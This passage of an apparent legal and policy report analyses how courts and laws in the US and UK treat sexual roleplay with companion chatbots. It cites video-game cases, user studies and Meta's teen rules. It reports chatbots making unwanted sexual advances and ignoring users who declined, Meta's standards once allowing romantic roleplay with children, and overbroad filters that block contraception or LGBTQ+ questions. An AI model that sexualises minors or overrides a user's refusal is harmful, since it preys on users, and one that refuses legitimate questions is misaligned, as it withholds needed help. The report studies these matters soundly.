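A defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE supported the company's attempt to appeal early, but the parties settled before any higher court decided whether the chatbot's output was speech. Conway's order does not bind other courts.

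## Does taking part in a story differ from reading one?

Character Technologies' lawyers compared a chatbot to a song when they argued in *Garcia* that the medium makes no difference. But a roleplay, unlike a song, changes in response to what the user types. American judges were debating whether such interactivity matters long before companion chatbots existed, mainly in cases about violent video games.

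### "All literature is interactive"

In 2000 Indianapolis adopted an ordinance to keep unaccompanied minors away from some arcade games. It extended the harmful-to-minors test to cover graphic violence as well as strong sexual content, and the manufacturers sued over the part on violence. In *American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick*, an opinion by Posner (2001), the Seventh Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction against the ordinance.

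Posner called the idea that games are different because they are interactive "superficial, in fact erroneous". He wrote that all literature is interactive, and "the better it is, the more interactive", because a good story makes readers identify with the characters, judge them and quarrel with them. As an example, he said that readers' protests made Dickens give *Great Expectations* a happy ending. The example is shaky, since Dickens changed the ending on the advice of the novelist Edward Bulwer-Lytton before the last instalment appeared.

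The city's main evidence was a pair of psychological studies that linked violent games to aggressive feelings. Posner objected that the studies did not show that interactivity, rather than the violent images, caused these feelings. He conceded that pressing a button might give a player "an even deeper surge of aggressive joy" than watching a film hero shoot villains, but he had seen no evidence that it did. He also left room for a narrower ordinance against games with no story, which he called "animated shooting galleries". By that reasoning, the sea voyage has a better claim to protection than a companion chat without a plot.

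Ten years later, the argument reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a challenge to a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. California said that games were a special problem because the player takes part in the violence and determines how it ends. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, replied that young readers had been choosing the plots of adventure books since at least 1969 by deciding which page to turn to. He wrote that taking part in the violence seemed "more a matter of degree than of kind", and quoted Posner in support.

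Scalia was more careful in a footnote, where he accepted that playing a violent game differs in kind from reading violent literature but held that the difference does not affect the game's constitutional protection. The majority therefore gave games and books the same legal status, which they could have even if games affect people more strongly.

Both rulings concerned violence, and the First Amendment's exception for obscenity doesn't cover violent material. Posner explained that a state may punish obscenity because it is offensive, without proving that it harms anyone. A chatbot company therefore can't defend an obscene reply by arguing that roleplay is no worse than reading. Interactivity matters more for protected text, such as a sexual scene that is lawful for adults or a mild romance that is lawful for everyone. To restrict that text because of its content, a state would have to prove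 a compelling need and draw its law narrowly, and the majority in *Brown* warned that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

### Alito's doubts

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the California law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He thought the majority was too quick to assume that a new technology was like an old one. He contrasted a reader of *Crime and Punishment*, who follows Raskolnikov as he kills a pawnbroker with an axe, with a player who sees the victim in three dimensions, decides to kill her and swings the axe himself. For most people, he wrote, "the two experiences will not be the same".

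Alito answered the point about adventure books in another footnote, saying that such a book has very few storylines and that print can never offer as many choices as a game. Even a trade association of game developers, which supported the industry's side, had told the Court that games are "far more concretely interactive" than literature. Scalia replied that if Alito was not sure whether games were different, California had failed to prove its case. That reply settles who wins when the evidence is uncertain, but it leaves open whether games are different. A developer writing its own policy doesn't have to prove that they are and can act on a suspicion.

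Alito relied on two features of games, realism and choice, but text roleplay has only choice. The user has to imagine the ship and the navigator, just as the reader of a novel would. The user's choices are far wider than in any game of 2011, because the user can type anything and the model will continue from there.

Roleplay is also interactive in a way that Posner's argument, which was about what happens in a reader's mind, doesn't cover. The text of *Ulysses* is the same for every reader, but a model's next reply depends on how the user responded to the last one. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbot characters as active, responsive agents whose feedback can create "an illusion of reciprocity". A character may bring up a divorce that the user mentioned last week, or make each scene a little more intense than the one before.

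That responsiveness can also protect the user. Someone who dislikes a chapter of a novel can only skip it or stop reading, but a roleplayer can object, rewrite the scene or ask for a different reply. Whether users end up with more or less control than readers is an empirical question.

### Sex lines and fantasy chat

Two older cases help to separate what a participant chooses from what happens afterwards. The first concerned Sable, the company whose recorded telephone messages were discussed earlier under community standards. In 1988 Congress banned both obscene and merely indecent commercial telephone messages, even for adults. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban on obscene messages and struck down the ban on indecent ones.

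The government defended the second ban by citing an earlier decision that let a regulator restrict an indecent radio broadcast. Justice White replied that a radio broadcast can surprise a listener, whereas a caller must take "affirmative steps" to hear a recording and is usually willing to pay for it. Taking part was therefore a reason for less regulation. An adult who asks a chatbot for a love scene has done at least as much to get it as a caller who dials a number.

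The argument is weaker when the user has asked for something else, such as a story about navigation, and gets a seduction. That user is in some ways closer to the radio listener, though closing the app is easy. The case is also of little help with live conversation. The statute covered messages made "directly or by recording device", so it applied to human operators too, but Sable sold recordings, and the justices did not have to consider a voice that adapts to the caller. Up to 50,000 people an hour could call one such number and hear the same message, which lasted two minutes at most.

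The second case involved two-way chat between people. Gilberto Valle, a New York City police officer, exchanged messages at night with members of a fetish website about kidnapping and killing women he knew, including his wife. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap. The trial judge then acquitted him because the evidence was insufficient, and the Second Circuit upheld the acquittal by two votes to one in *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015).

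Investigators had read Valle's chats with 24 people and classified those with 21 of them as fantasy, but claimed that the other three sets contained elements of real crime. The trial judge found the same kinds of details in both groups of chats, including kidnapping dates, prices, supposed surveillance and ovens big enough for a person. Valle had agreed to kidnap three women on the same day in places spread over thousands of miles. The planned dates passed, and the correspondents moved on to another woman. None of them tried to learn the others' real names.

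Valle participated in these stories as fully as anyone can in writing, and he sent his correspondents photographs of the real women. The Second Circuit still held that fantasising about a crime is not a crime, even when the fantasy is about a real person. Judge Parker added that fantasies of violence against women contribute to "a culture of exploitation", but that criminal law need not address every harm. For users, then, the case supports the view that taking part changes little, because helping to write a story is not the same as doing what it describes.

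But conspiracy depends on what the participants intend to do to somebody else, so the judges had no reason to consider whether one correspondent had pushed another further than he wanted to go. With a companion chatbot, that is the more important question, because the other participant is a commercial product.

### What users complain about

Character.AI, the service in the *Garcia* case, lets users create and share characters. Kieserman and colleagues gathered 5.8 million character descriptions from it and analysed the 1,468 most popular and another 1,000 chosen at random. They also analysed 2,078 posts from Reddit forums for the service's users.

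| What the description contained | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power, such as a boss and an assistant | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

Little of this subject matter is new. The researchers point out that romance novels and fan fiction already feature mafia bosses and kidnappers who win over their captives. They also warn that a description shows how its creator wanted the character to behave, not how the character behaves in a chat. They had to rely on the Reddit posts to learn about behavior in chats.

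A small group of posters described sexual or romantic turns they had not wanted. One had hoped for a slow romance, but the character proposed marriage after a single compliment. Others were disturbed when characters flirted in stories about parents and children. One user posted a screenshot of a coercive scene, with a warning that it might be distressing. When a character behaved badly, posters blamed the company, the character's creator or the user.

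Kieserman and colleagues report that posters complained far more often about too little sexual content than too much. Filters cut off replies halfway, and one user said they blocked even cuddling and kissing. Another missed a favourite character who had once been adventurous but was now passive, forgot things and never took the initiative. That complaint was mainly about wanting a partner who would help to move the story along, not about sex. The users who complained of too much sexual content found that their characters did this too much.

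"Far more common" is an impression, since the researchers give no count for either group and say they wanted to describe the range of experiences. The comparison also depends on timing, because Character.AI had tightened its filters over the previous few years, which would prompt complaints about too little sexual content and remove some causes of complaints about too much. People who had left the service in disgust were probably less likely to stay on a forum for its fans. The service had over 20 million active users, so the 2,078 posts can come from at most about one user in 10,000.

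App-store reviews are more likely to include people who stopped using the app. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines reviews in which users complained of sexual behaviour by Replika, a companion chatbot that had been in the major app stores since 2017. The sample appears to have been about 800 reviews, since the 21 that criticised the company behind the app made up 2.6%. Many reviewers called the chatbot "weird" and were surprised by its sudden shift towards sexual content. Some had expected a platonic companion or a therapeutic conversation, as the company had marketed it. Minors expressed fear less often but frequently expressed disgust.

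One reviewer accused the company of hypocrisy for promoting the chatbot as a romantic or sexual partner and later denying that intent. If the reviewer is right, customers bought the same chatbot for incompatible purposes, and a reply that satisfied one would have upset another.

These reviews are good evidence that a considerable number of people had such experiences, but they cannot show how common the experiences were, because the researchers selected reviews that complained of unwanted advances. The Replika study therefore does not contradict the Character.AI finding, which is based mostly on people who were still interested enough in a service to discuss it. Both studies also depend on what users chose to write. Without full conversation logs, nobody can check whether an advance was unprompted or followed an ambiguous message from the user.

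On 24 November 2026, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper about how people in the UK engage with AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), an Ofcom news release of the same day, compares the share of children in its title with two thirds of adults and reports that both groups turn to chatbots for companionship. These figures show how many people a common problem would affect. They do not measure sexual roleplay, since a child who asks a chatbot only about fractions also counts as a user.

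None of this evidence compares taking part in a story with reading one, so the gap Posner found in the research of 2000 remains for roleplay. To address it, researchers could have some adult volunteers write a romantic story with a model, then give each transcript to another volunteer to read. Both groups would see the same words, so any difference in how they felt afterwards would come from taking part. Researchers would have to assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose roleplay may differ from those who choose novels.

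### Harms of content and harms of conduct

Some complaints are about content, or what the words describe, and a reader could make the same objection to the passage in a printed book. Others are about conduct, or what the system does to this user at this point in the conversation. It may ignore a refusal, steer a scene somewhere the user did not want it to go, or keep returning to a subject the user has dropped. The complaint about the marriage proposal on Character.AI is only about conduct, since a marriage proposal would be unobjectionable in a novel.

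Suppose that in the sea voyage, the navigator either describes a night together in explicit detail or only takes the passenger's hand. In either case, the user may have asked for it or may have just typed that they would rather not have a romance.

| | The user asked for it | The user had declined |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reply | Possible harm of content | Possible harm of both kinds |
| Mild reply | Neither | Possible harm of conduct |

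A jury that applied the Miller test to the reply alone would reach the same verdict in both columns. If the jurors assessed more of the exchange, they would see the refusal, but no part of the test covers it. The mild reply is not obscene, even if it is the tenth in a row to ignore the same request.

Older law takes some account of unwilling audiences. In *Sable*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished calls that people choose to make from public displays and unsolicited mailings, which they have no meaningful chance to avoid. That distinction concerns how a message first reaches someone, so it is less useful for a user who opened the app willingly and changed their mind at turn 60.

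Labels have a similar limit. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that Character.AI could let users hide characters intended for intimacy, or add tags and warnings like those on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. This would help people avoid subjects they dislike. But a character designed as a kind uncle would presumably be tagged "family", and that tag would be no use if the uncle began to flirt. The researchers accept that warnings are not enough and expect that someone will also have to audit the output.

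An auditor would need a rule about behaviour, such as "when the user declines a romantic turn, drop it". Some newer laws on companion chatbots likewise regulate features of the service instead of the text. But fiction makes even a simple rule hard to apply, because a refusal can come from the character or from the user. If the passenger steps back and tells the navigator to stop, the user may be enjoying a romance with a reluctant heroine or may want the scene to end. The words are the same either way, as they were in Valle's "real" and "fantasy" chats.

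The judges in *Valle* could resolve the ambiguity by looking at what the correspondents did outside the chat. A model usually has only the conversation, but it can step out of the story and ask the user. A developer can require this in the system prompt, but doing so interrupts users who were happy with the scene, and interruptions were among the things the Reddit posters disliked most about the filters.

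## What happens when a law on sexual content covers pictures but not text?

Lawmakers who want to regulate companion chatbots have mostly had to start from statutes about pictures. Suppose an app sends a 15-year-old user an explicit scene between two adult characters. In Britain the company would need an age check if the scene were a drawing, but not if it were prose. California and Texas have passed newer laws aimed at chatbots, but these also don't cover all such prose.

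American child pornography law covers images but not text because it protects the children who are photographed or filmed. That reason doesn't apply to age checks, which protect children who might otherwise see or read sexual material.

### Two exclusions in one British Act

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines pornographic content as content whose nature makes it reasonable to assume it was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. Writing can meet that definition, but the Act excludes text in two places, once in its rules for content that users share and once in its rules for content that a service publishes itself.

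Section 61 applies to material that users post for one another or find through a search engine. It lists the content from which children need the most protection, including pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but leaves out pornography that "consists only of text". Section 79, which applies to pornography that a service publishes itself, has the same exclusion. The exclusion still applies if the text comes with an emoji or a non-pornographic GIF. Since January 2025, a company that publishes any other kind of pornography has had to use "highly effective" age checks so that children cannot normally encounter it.

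Under section 79 of the Online Safety Act, a service publishes content even when an automated tool generates it in response to a user's prompt and only that user can see it, "no matter for how short a time". The Act therefore settles expressly what the Court of Appeal had to work out in *GS*, which is whether one reader is enough for publication. The section covers a picture that a chatbot makes for one user, and would also cover a page of prose if text were not excluded.

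Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, describes the rule in its explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) as covering "pornographic images, video or audio online, including via chatbots". Because the rule covers audio, the company needs an age check if the app has a voice feature that reads the explicit scene aloud, even though it could display the same words without a check.

The exclusion in section 79 mentions GIFs, emoji and symbols, but not still pictures such as photographs or drawings. Many companion apps show a portrait of the character beside the chat. If a court decided that the portrait accompanies each reply, explicit text next to it would no longer be excluded, even if the portrait itself was not sexual.

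The Act's coverage also depends on the type of service. Ofcom explained in February 2026 that a chatbot is outside the Act altogether if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom was then investigating X over sexual deepfakes that people had made with the Grok chatbot and shared on the platform, but said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Act's general duties may therefore not apply to a private chatbot even when it makes pictures, and if it writes only text, the pornography duties do not apply either.

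Some well-known chatbots do fall within the Act, for example because they search the web. Even for these, section 61 excludes explicit text from the list of the most harmful material. Some of that text might fall into a residual category for other content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. The company would have to decide that for itself, which it does not have to do for a pornographic picture.

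### The investigation into Joi.com

On 15 January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs the companion chatbot service Joi.com. Ofcom was concerned that Novi might not be using effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. Joi.com had almost 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

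Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) shows that the regulator brought the case under sections 12 and 36. Section 12 protects children on services where users can encounter one another's content, and section 36 requires the company to assess whether children can access the service. Ofcom was therefore treating Joi.com as a service on which people share material, not only as a publisher of its own pornography. A similar service without sharing might have been outside section 12. The text-only exclusion would have applied to either kind of service, so the investigation must have depended on something other than written chat.

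Novi then added age checks to the site. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom closed the case on 31 July 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the law, because enforcement was no longer a priority. The age checks benefit children, since a check at the entrance to a service keeps them from its text as well as its pictures. But a competitor could respond by dropping the pictures and keeping the chat, and the case left no ruling on whether that would avoid the need for age checks.

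### How Britain plans to close the gap

In March 2026 Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, proposed amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. They would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content, or to supply one without assessing the risk. Peers voted 203 to 148 for the amendment on chatbots that promote terrorism, de Wolfe reported for LBC. It carried a maximum sentence of five years. Kidron argued that the whole group of amendments was needed because chatbots were coercing children and drawing them into sexual conversations.

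RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains that the government preferred to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act. It proposed letting ministers amend the Act by regulation, and UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that the Lords approved this power the same day by 83 votes to 64. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Kidron objected that the power did not define a chatbot, dealt only with "illegal" harms and gave families nowhere to take a complaint. She also said that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so when one harms a child there is no perpetrator to pursue.

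Lord Clement-Jones, who supported her, wanted the regulations to say that nobody needs to prove human intent behind a chatbot's output. "A bot does not intend harm, but it can be designed to cause it," he said, according to Hansard. He also wanted the regulations to define who controls a system at each stage of its supply. The Chinese courts had to decide this for themselves in the AlienChat and Yuyao cases.

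On 14 April, MPs rejected the proposal to criminalise developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). Two days later, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on it. The government had offered to report by the end of the year on what it had or had not done, which she called "process not action" (Hansard, 2026, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). The minister, Lord Hanson, replied that both sides shared the aim but disagreed about what could be enforced. The government's power is now in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

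Of Kidron's points, the one about illegality matters most for explicit prose. A written sex scene between adults does not usually become illegal when a 14-year-old reads it, so regulations limited to illegal content would leave both text-only exclusions unchanged.

A separate plan, under a different statute, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, deals with lawful sexual material. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published it in June in *Growing up in the online world* (2026). The plan covers writing as well as pictures, since its description of "romantic companion apps" refers to content in "text, images, audio or video". But the department described the restrictions in three slightly different ways.

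| Part of the June document | What people under 18 could not use |
|---|---|
| Foreword | Features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction" |
| Summary | Services that "primarily offer sexualised content", and features of other chatbots that enable "sexually explicit or sexual role-playing content" |
| Chapter on chatbots | Services whose primary purpose is "to provide sexual relationships", and features of general-purpose chatbots that "enable sexually explicit interaction" |

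Some chatbots would fall under one of these versions but not another. A general assistant might have no romance mode but still write an explicit love scene when a user asks. Because it has no feature "specifically designed" for this, the version in the foreword might not apply, but the version in the chapter probably would. If the passenger and the navigator flirt and the scene ends at the cabin door, that may be sexual roleplay but it isn't explicit, so only the version in the summary would cover it.

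The chapter on chatbots does not define roleplay. In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology repeated the summary's wording and said later regulations would define in detail which chatbots are covered. It added that chatbots would have to give everyone under 18 regular breaks and that customer-service chatbots would be exempt from the new measures. The first regulations, due before Parliament by the end of 2026, concern a ban on social media for under-16s. The department promised the remaining regulations within a year of the July document.

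The plan was still pending on 22 October, when Ofcom published a review of content harmful to children. Ofcom recommended adding two categories, on body stigma and depression, to the Online Safety Act. According to Reed Smith, it did not recommend adding chatbot content, because new legislation might deal with it. Ofcom found that children already turn to chatbots for companionship, but the exclusions apply as Parliament wrote them in 2023 until the regulations appear.

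### What California's law leaves out

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), on 13 October 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or "directly stating that the minor ...".

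Those two clauses leave out a great deal of writing. The chatbot could narrate an explicit scene between two adult characters, describe what its own character is doing, or write an erotic short story, and none of these is visual or tells the minor to do anything. Reading the scene aloud would not make it visual either, so California and Britain treat a voice feature in opposite ways.

Roleplay also makes the second clause hard to apply. When the chatbot's character propositions the user's, the operator could argue that the chatbot was addressing a fictional adult and not the minor at the keyboard, and the word "directly" supports that argument. A lawyer for the minor could reply that the user speaks as that character and is the only person reading.

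The legislators knew how to describe sexual conversation, because the bill exempts chatbots in video games only if they stick to the game and "cannot discuss" certain topics, including sexually explicit conduct. So a game character that can talk about sex may be subject to the law, but the clause that protects minors does not forbid it to talk about sex.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The number of violations depends on the unit of assessment. Twelve unlawful replies might count as twelve violations, worth at least $12,000. But the duty is to take reasonable measures, so a court could also find that the operator committed a single violation by not having a filter.

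### Texas names the conversation

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has separate clauses for pictures and text. The first bars developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The second bars intentionally developing or distributing a system that simulates or describes sexual conduct in text conversations while imitating a child under 18.

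The text clause regulates an interaction, based on who the system pretends to be and what kind of conversation it has. Prosecutors in *Arthur* had to show that each story was obscene, but Texas does not have to show that any reply is obscene. The user's age doesn't matter either. The ban applies to a service whose customers are all adults, but not when the system plays an adult, even if the user is 12.

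Much depends on the word "intentionally". A company that advertises such a character would struggle to deny intent. The developer of a general assistant could argue that it never meant its model to play such a character and that a user prompted it to. The state might then look for evidence like that used by the Shanghai court, such as changes to the system prompt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

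The clause may be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Under *Free Speech Coalition*, a state cannot ban a description of an imaginary child simply because of its subject, and the Texas clause has no exception for serious value. Read literally, it could cover a simulator that trains social workers to respond when a child discloses abuse. Texas could answer that it is regulating the design of a product, and that most of the conversations it is targeting would be obscene anyway. The second argument is weaker because the statute does not require obscenity.

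The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, takes a third approach. As introduced, it would ban companion chatbots for minors, require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, and make it an offence to offer a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly ignoring, a risk that it will induce minors to "engage in, describe, or simulate" sexually explicit conduct. Because those verbs refer to what the minor does, they fit roleplay, in which the user writes half the lines, better than California's clause does. They fit less well when a chatbot writes an explicit story and the minor only reads it, though the ban on companions might cover that case separately.

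This table compares the British rules on pornography, before the planned changes, with the two state laws on chatbots as their legislatures passed them. It applies to cases where the operator knows that the user is a minor.

| What the chatbot produces | UK | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit picture of adults | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An explicit written scene between adults | Excluded | Not covered | Not covered |
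| The same scene read aloud | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A written reply telling the user to engage in sexual conduct | Excluded | Covered | Not covered |
| A sexual text conversation in which the chatbot imitates a child | Excluded | Not covered | Covered |

None of the three covers the second row, which is the most ordinary kind of erotic writing.

### One third of what?

Texas also has the age-check law at issue in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which does cover descriptions in words. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. Justice Thomas reasoned that asking adults to prove their age burdens their rights only incidentally, so the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have required Texas to show that it could not protect children in a way that burdened adults less.

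The law's challengers objected that it covers only sites where pornography makes up more than a third of the content, which leaves out search engines and social media, where children can also find it. Thomas replied that Texas could reasonably regard sites with a higher proportion of pornography as less suitable for children.

An examiner can apply the threshold to a video site by going through its library, although the answer may depend on whether the examiner counts films or minutes. A chatbot has no library, so suppose a companion site offers 1,000 characters, 200 of them intended for sexual roleplay. In one month it sends a million replies, and 350,000 of them are sexual. The sexual replies average 200 words and the others average 100.

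| What the examiner counts | Sexual | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Replies | 350,000 | 1,000,000 | 35% |
| Words in replies | 70 million | 135 million | 52% |

The site is below the threshold by the first measure and above it by the other two. Nobody can read a million replies, so the company would probably rely on a classifier, whose errors could also affect the result. Using a classifier that missed 15% of the sexual replies and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, the company would measure a share of 31%, just low enough to avoid the age check.

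Before it sends a user the first reply, the company has to decide whether to check their age. But it learns what share of its material is harmful to minors only after a month of conversations, and next month's users may want something else. "Harmful to minors" is also a narrower legal category than "sexual". It depends partly on the material as a whole, so an accurate count would require someone to decide what the whole is in each of thousands of conversations.

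Even a perfect count of explicit replies would be of little use to a parent. The overall proportion of explicit material on a video site gives some idea of what a child browsing it will come across. But a child talking to a chatbot sees only their own conversation, which may be entirely explicit on a service where 1% of replies are explicit, or entirely innocent on one where half are. Explicit replies will almost always make up far less than a third of a general assistant's output, whatever it writes for the children who use it.

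A legislature could avoid the arithmetic by classifying services by their purpose, as the British plan does with its "primary purpose" test. That test relies on advertising, character descriptions and system prompts, which exist before anybody starts a conversation. The test is also easier to dispute, since a company that sells a companionship app can say that sex was never the app's main purpose. To address this, the British plan also restricts individual features of general-purpose chatbots.

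### Objections to covering text

The simplest fix would be to delete the exclusions for text-only content. Civil libertarians would have good reason to object, because fan fiction archives and online sellers of erotic novels would then need age checks for prose that a teenager can find in a public library. The British plan avoids this by adding a rule for chatbots instead. Its supporters still have to explain why a company should check ages before a model writes a scene but not before a website displays the same scene in a novel.

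The government argues that roleplay affects children differently. Its June document includes an account from Childline, a counselling service, of a 13-year-old girl who had seen "way more explicit stuff online" but found that roleplay "feels more real". According to a footnote, such accounts are not necessarily direct quotations. More than 80% of respondents to the full consultation were worried about explicit content and sexual discussions with chatbots, but these respondents were self-selected. The account and the responses are a reason for caution, but they do not prove that roleplay harms children.

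In Britain, ministers can act on it, and they have said they will act if something "looks like it could cause real harm". An American legislature would have more trouble, at least with mild material, because *Brown* requires better evidence before a state restricts speech that is protected for minors. An age check would be easier to defend under *Paxton* if the legislature limited it to writing that is harmful to minors. That rule would be narrower than a ban on "sexual role-playing", which could include a kiss.

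Vague rules may also make companies block too much. A developer that faces a large fine and has no definition of sexual roleplay could have its model refuse a teenager's questions about contraception or about being gay. One young person told the British consultation that the internet helps children in LGBTQ+ communities "feel safe, especially when they can't come out to anyone in real life". The government can reply that it will not require age checks for general-purpose chatbots and is restricting explicit features, not information. An express exception for education would make that reply more convincing.

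Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. Assembly Bill 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of any of several harms, including sexually explicit interaction with the child. He thought such broad restrictions might amount to banning minors from using these products. He had a point about the drafting, since a model's output varies and hardly any developer could promise that it would never include such a scene. A duty to take reasonable measures, like the one in SB 243, would be easier to meet and could cover text just as well as pictures.

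Adults also object to identity checks on privacy grounds. A chat log can be more embarrassing than a list of watched videos because it contains the user's fantasies in their own words, and an identity check could connect it to their name. Section 81 of the Online Safety Act requires companies to record how they considered privacy when choosing a method, and it allows them to estimate a user's age instead of verifying it. California avoids the problem by protecting only users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, but an operator that never asks for users' ages may never learn which of them are minors.

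Children can also get around the checks. The July document cites research by Internet Matters, a British charity, in which 32% of children said they had done so, most commonly by giving a false birthdate (13%) or using someone else's account (9%). A highly effective check should stop children from using a false birthdate but may not stop them from borrowing an account. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom's October review found no significant change in children's reported exposure to harmful content in the first nine months of the child-safety duties. That finding covers every kind of harmful content, so it is a poor measure of age checks on pornography. Ofcom had judged in July that those checks were helping.

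In California, a family that thinks a chatbot has harmed their child can sue the operator, but in Texas they have to persuade the attorney general to act. In Britain, as Kidron told the Lords, Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and the government's plan for sexual roleplay doesn't include such a duty.

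## Can film ratings tell a chatbot what to say to a teenager?

Where the law does not restrict written romance, the company that runs a chatbot decides what a 15-year-old may read. Meta, which offers chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, first gave its staff sample replies marked acceptable or unacceptable. In October 2025 it told parents that it would follow a standard they already knew, the American film rating PG-13.

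### Rulings on sample replies

The rulings were in an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which the journalist Jeff Horwitz described in Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025). Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and employees and contractors used it to build and train the chatbots. It often gave a verdict on a sample request or reply. "Acceptable" meant only that a chatbot was allowed to answer that way, not that Meta thought the answer ideal.

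The document allowed chatbots to flirt with children, take part in romantic roleplay with them and praise their looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and said that company policy prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to release the revised document.

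Sample rulings help a contractor, who can compare a new reply with the nearest example, much as a lawyer looks for a precedent. But a contractor will follow a bad example as faithfully as a good one. Meta also made a more basic mistake than choosing a few bad samples. Its document graded romance with a child by degree, as film ratings grade content, and permitted some wording while forbidding stronger wording. The real objection was to a chatbot courting a child at all.

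Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor whom Horwitz interviewed, distinguished between a platform that lets users post troubling material and one that produces it. Meta's next standard covered both user posts and material the platform itself produced.

### The dispute over PG-13

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced new settings for Teen Accounts, its Instagram accounts for users under 18. *Instagram announces new PG-13 content standards for teen users* (Najib, 2025) reported that PG-13 ratings would guide the settings. Teenagers would get them automatically and would need a parent's permission to leave them. Most of the announcement covered posts, accounts and searches, but one item extended the standard to AI. In the reworded version now online, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), Meta says chatbots should not give teenagers inappropriate replies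 that "would feel out of place in a movie rated for ages 13+".

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, runs the film rating system and owns the "PG-13" trademark. It objected at once that Meta had not contacted it, and two weeks later sent a cease-and-desist letter. Ortutay (2025), in *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*, reports that the association told Meta to dissociate its "Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the ratings and called Meta's claims "false and highly misleading".

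TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using 'PG-13'* quotes the Motion Picture Association's reasons for objecting. Independent parents rate a film by watching all of it, weighing various factors in context and reaching a consensus, whereas Meta seemed to rely heavily on automated tools. The association feared the comparison would erode the trust it had built with parents over decades.

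Stone replied that Meta had never claimed the ratings board would assess Instagram content. The company said it wanted to explain its policies in terms parents understood. It also called its references to PG-13 "nominative fair use", a trademark rule that lets people use a name to refer to the thing it names. These points reasonably answer the charge that Meta implied a partnership, but they are less convincing on whether automated tools can apply the standard. The published criteria are full of words like "generally" and "brief", which get much of their meaning from how the board applies them.

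In December Meta changed "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". It settled with the Motion Picture Association on 31 March 2026, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta agreed to use the term "PG-13" much less and to add a disclaimer that the association neither rates nor endorses anything on Instagram. Meta said its policies were "not changing", so the settlement affected how it describes its standard to parents but not what its chatbots may say to their children.

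### How the board rates a film

The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require every rater to be the parent of a child aged 5 to 15 when they join, and to have no other connection to the entertainment industry. The association keeps most raters' names secret to protect them from pressure.

A group of raters watches the completed film, and each fills in a preliminary ballot. They then discuss the film, agree on a rating and fill in final ballots that list the content that led to it. They consider the whole film, including its themes, language, violence, nudity, sexual activity and drug use. The rating is meant to reflect the opinion of most American parents. Raters do not evaluate a film's quality or social value, so the process has no equivalent of the serious-value question in the Miller test.

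A PG-13 rating warns parents that some material may be inappropriate for children under 13, but it doesn't bar anyone from seeing the film. An R rating, the next one up, requires children under 17 to bring a parent or guardian. Meta applies PG-13 more strictly than cinemas do, making its own version the default limit for everyone from 13 to 17, even though a 17-year-old can watch an R-rated film alone.

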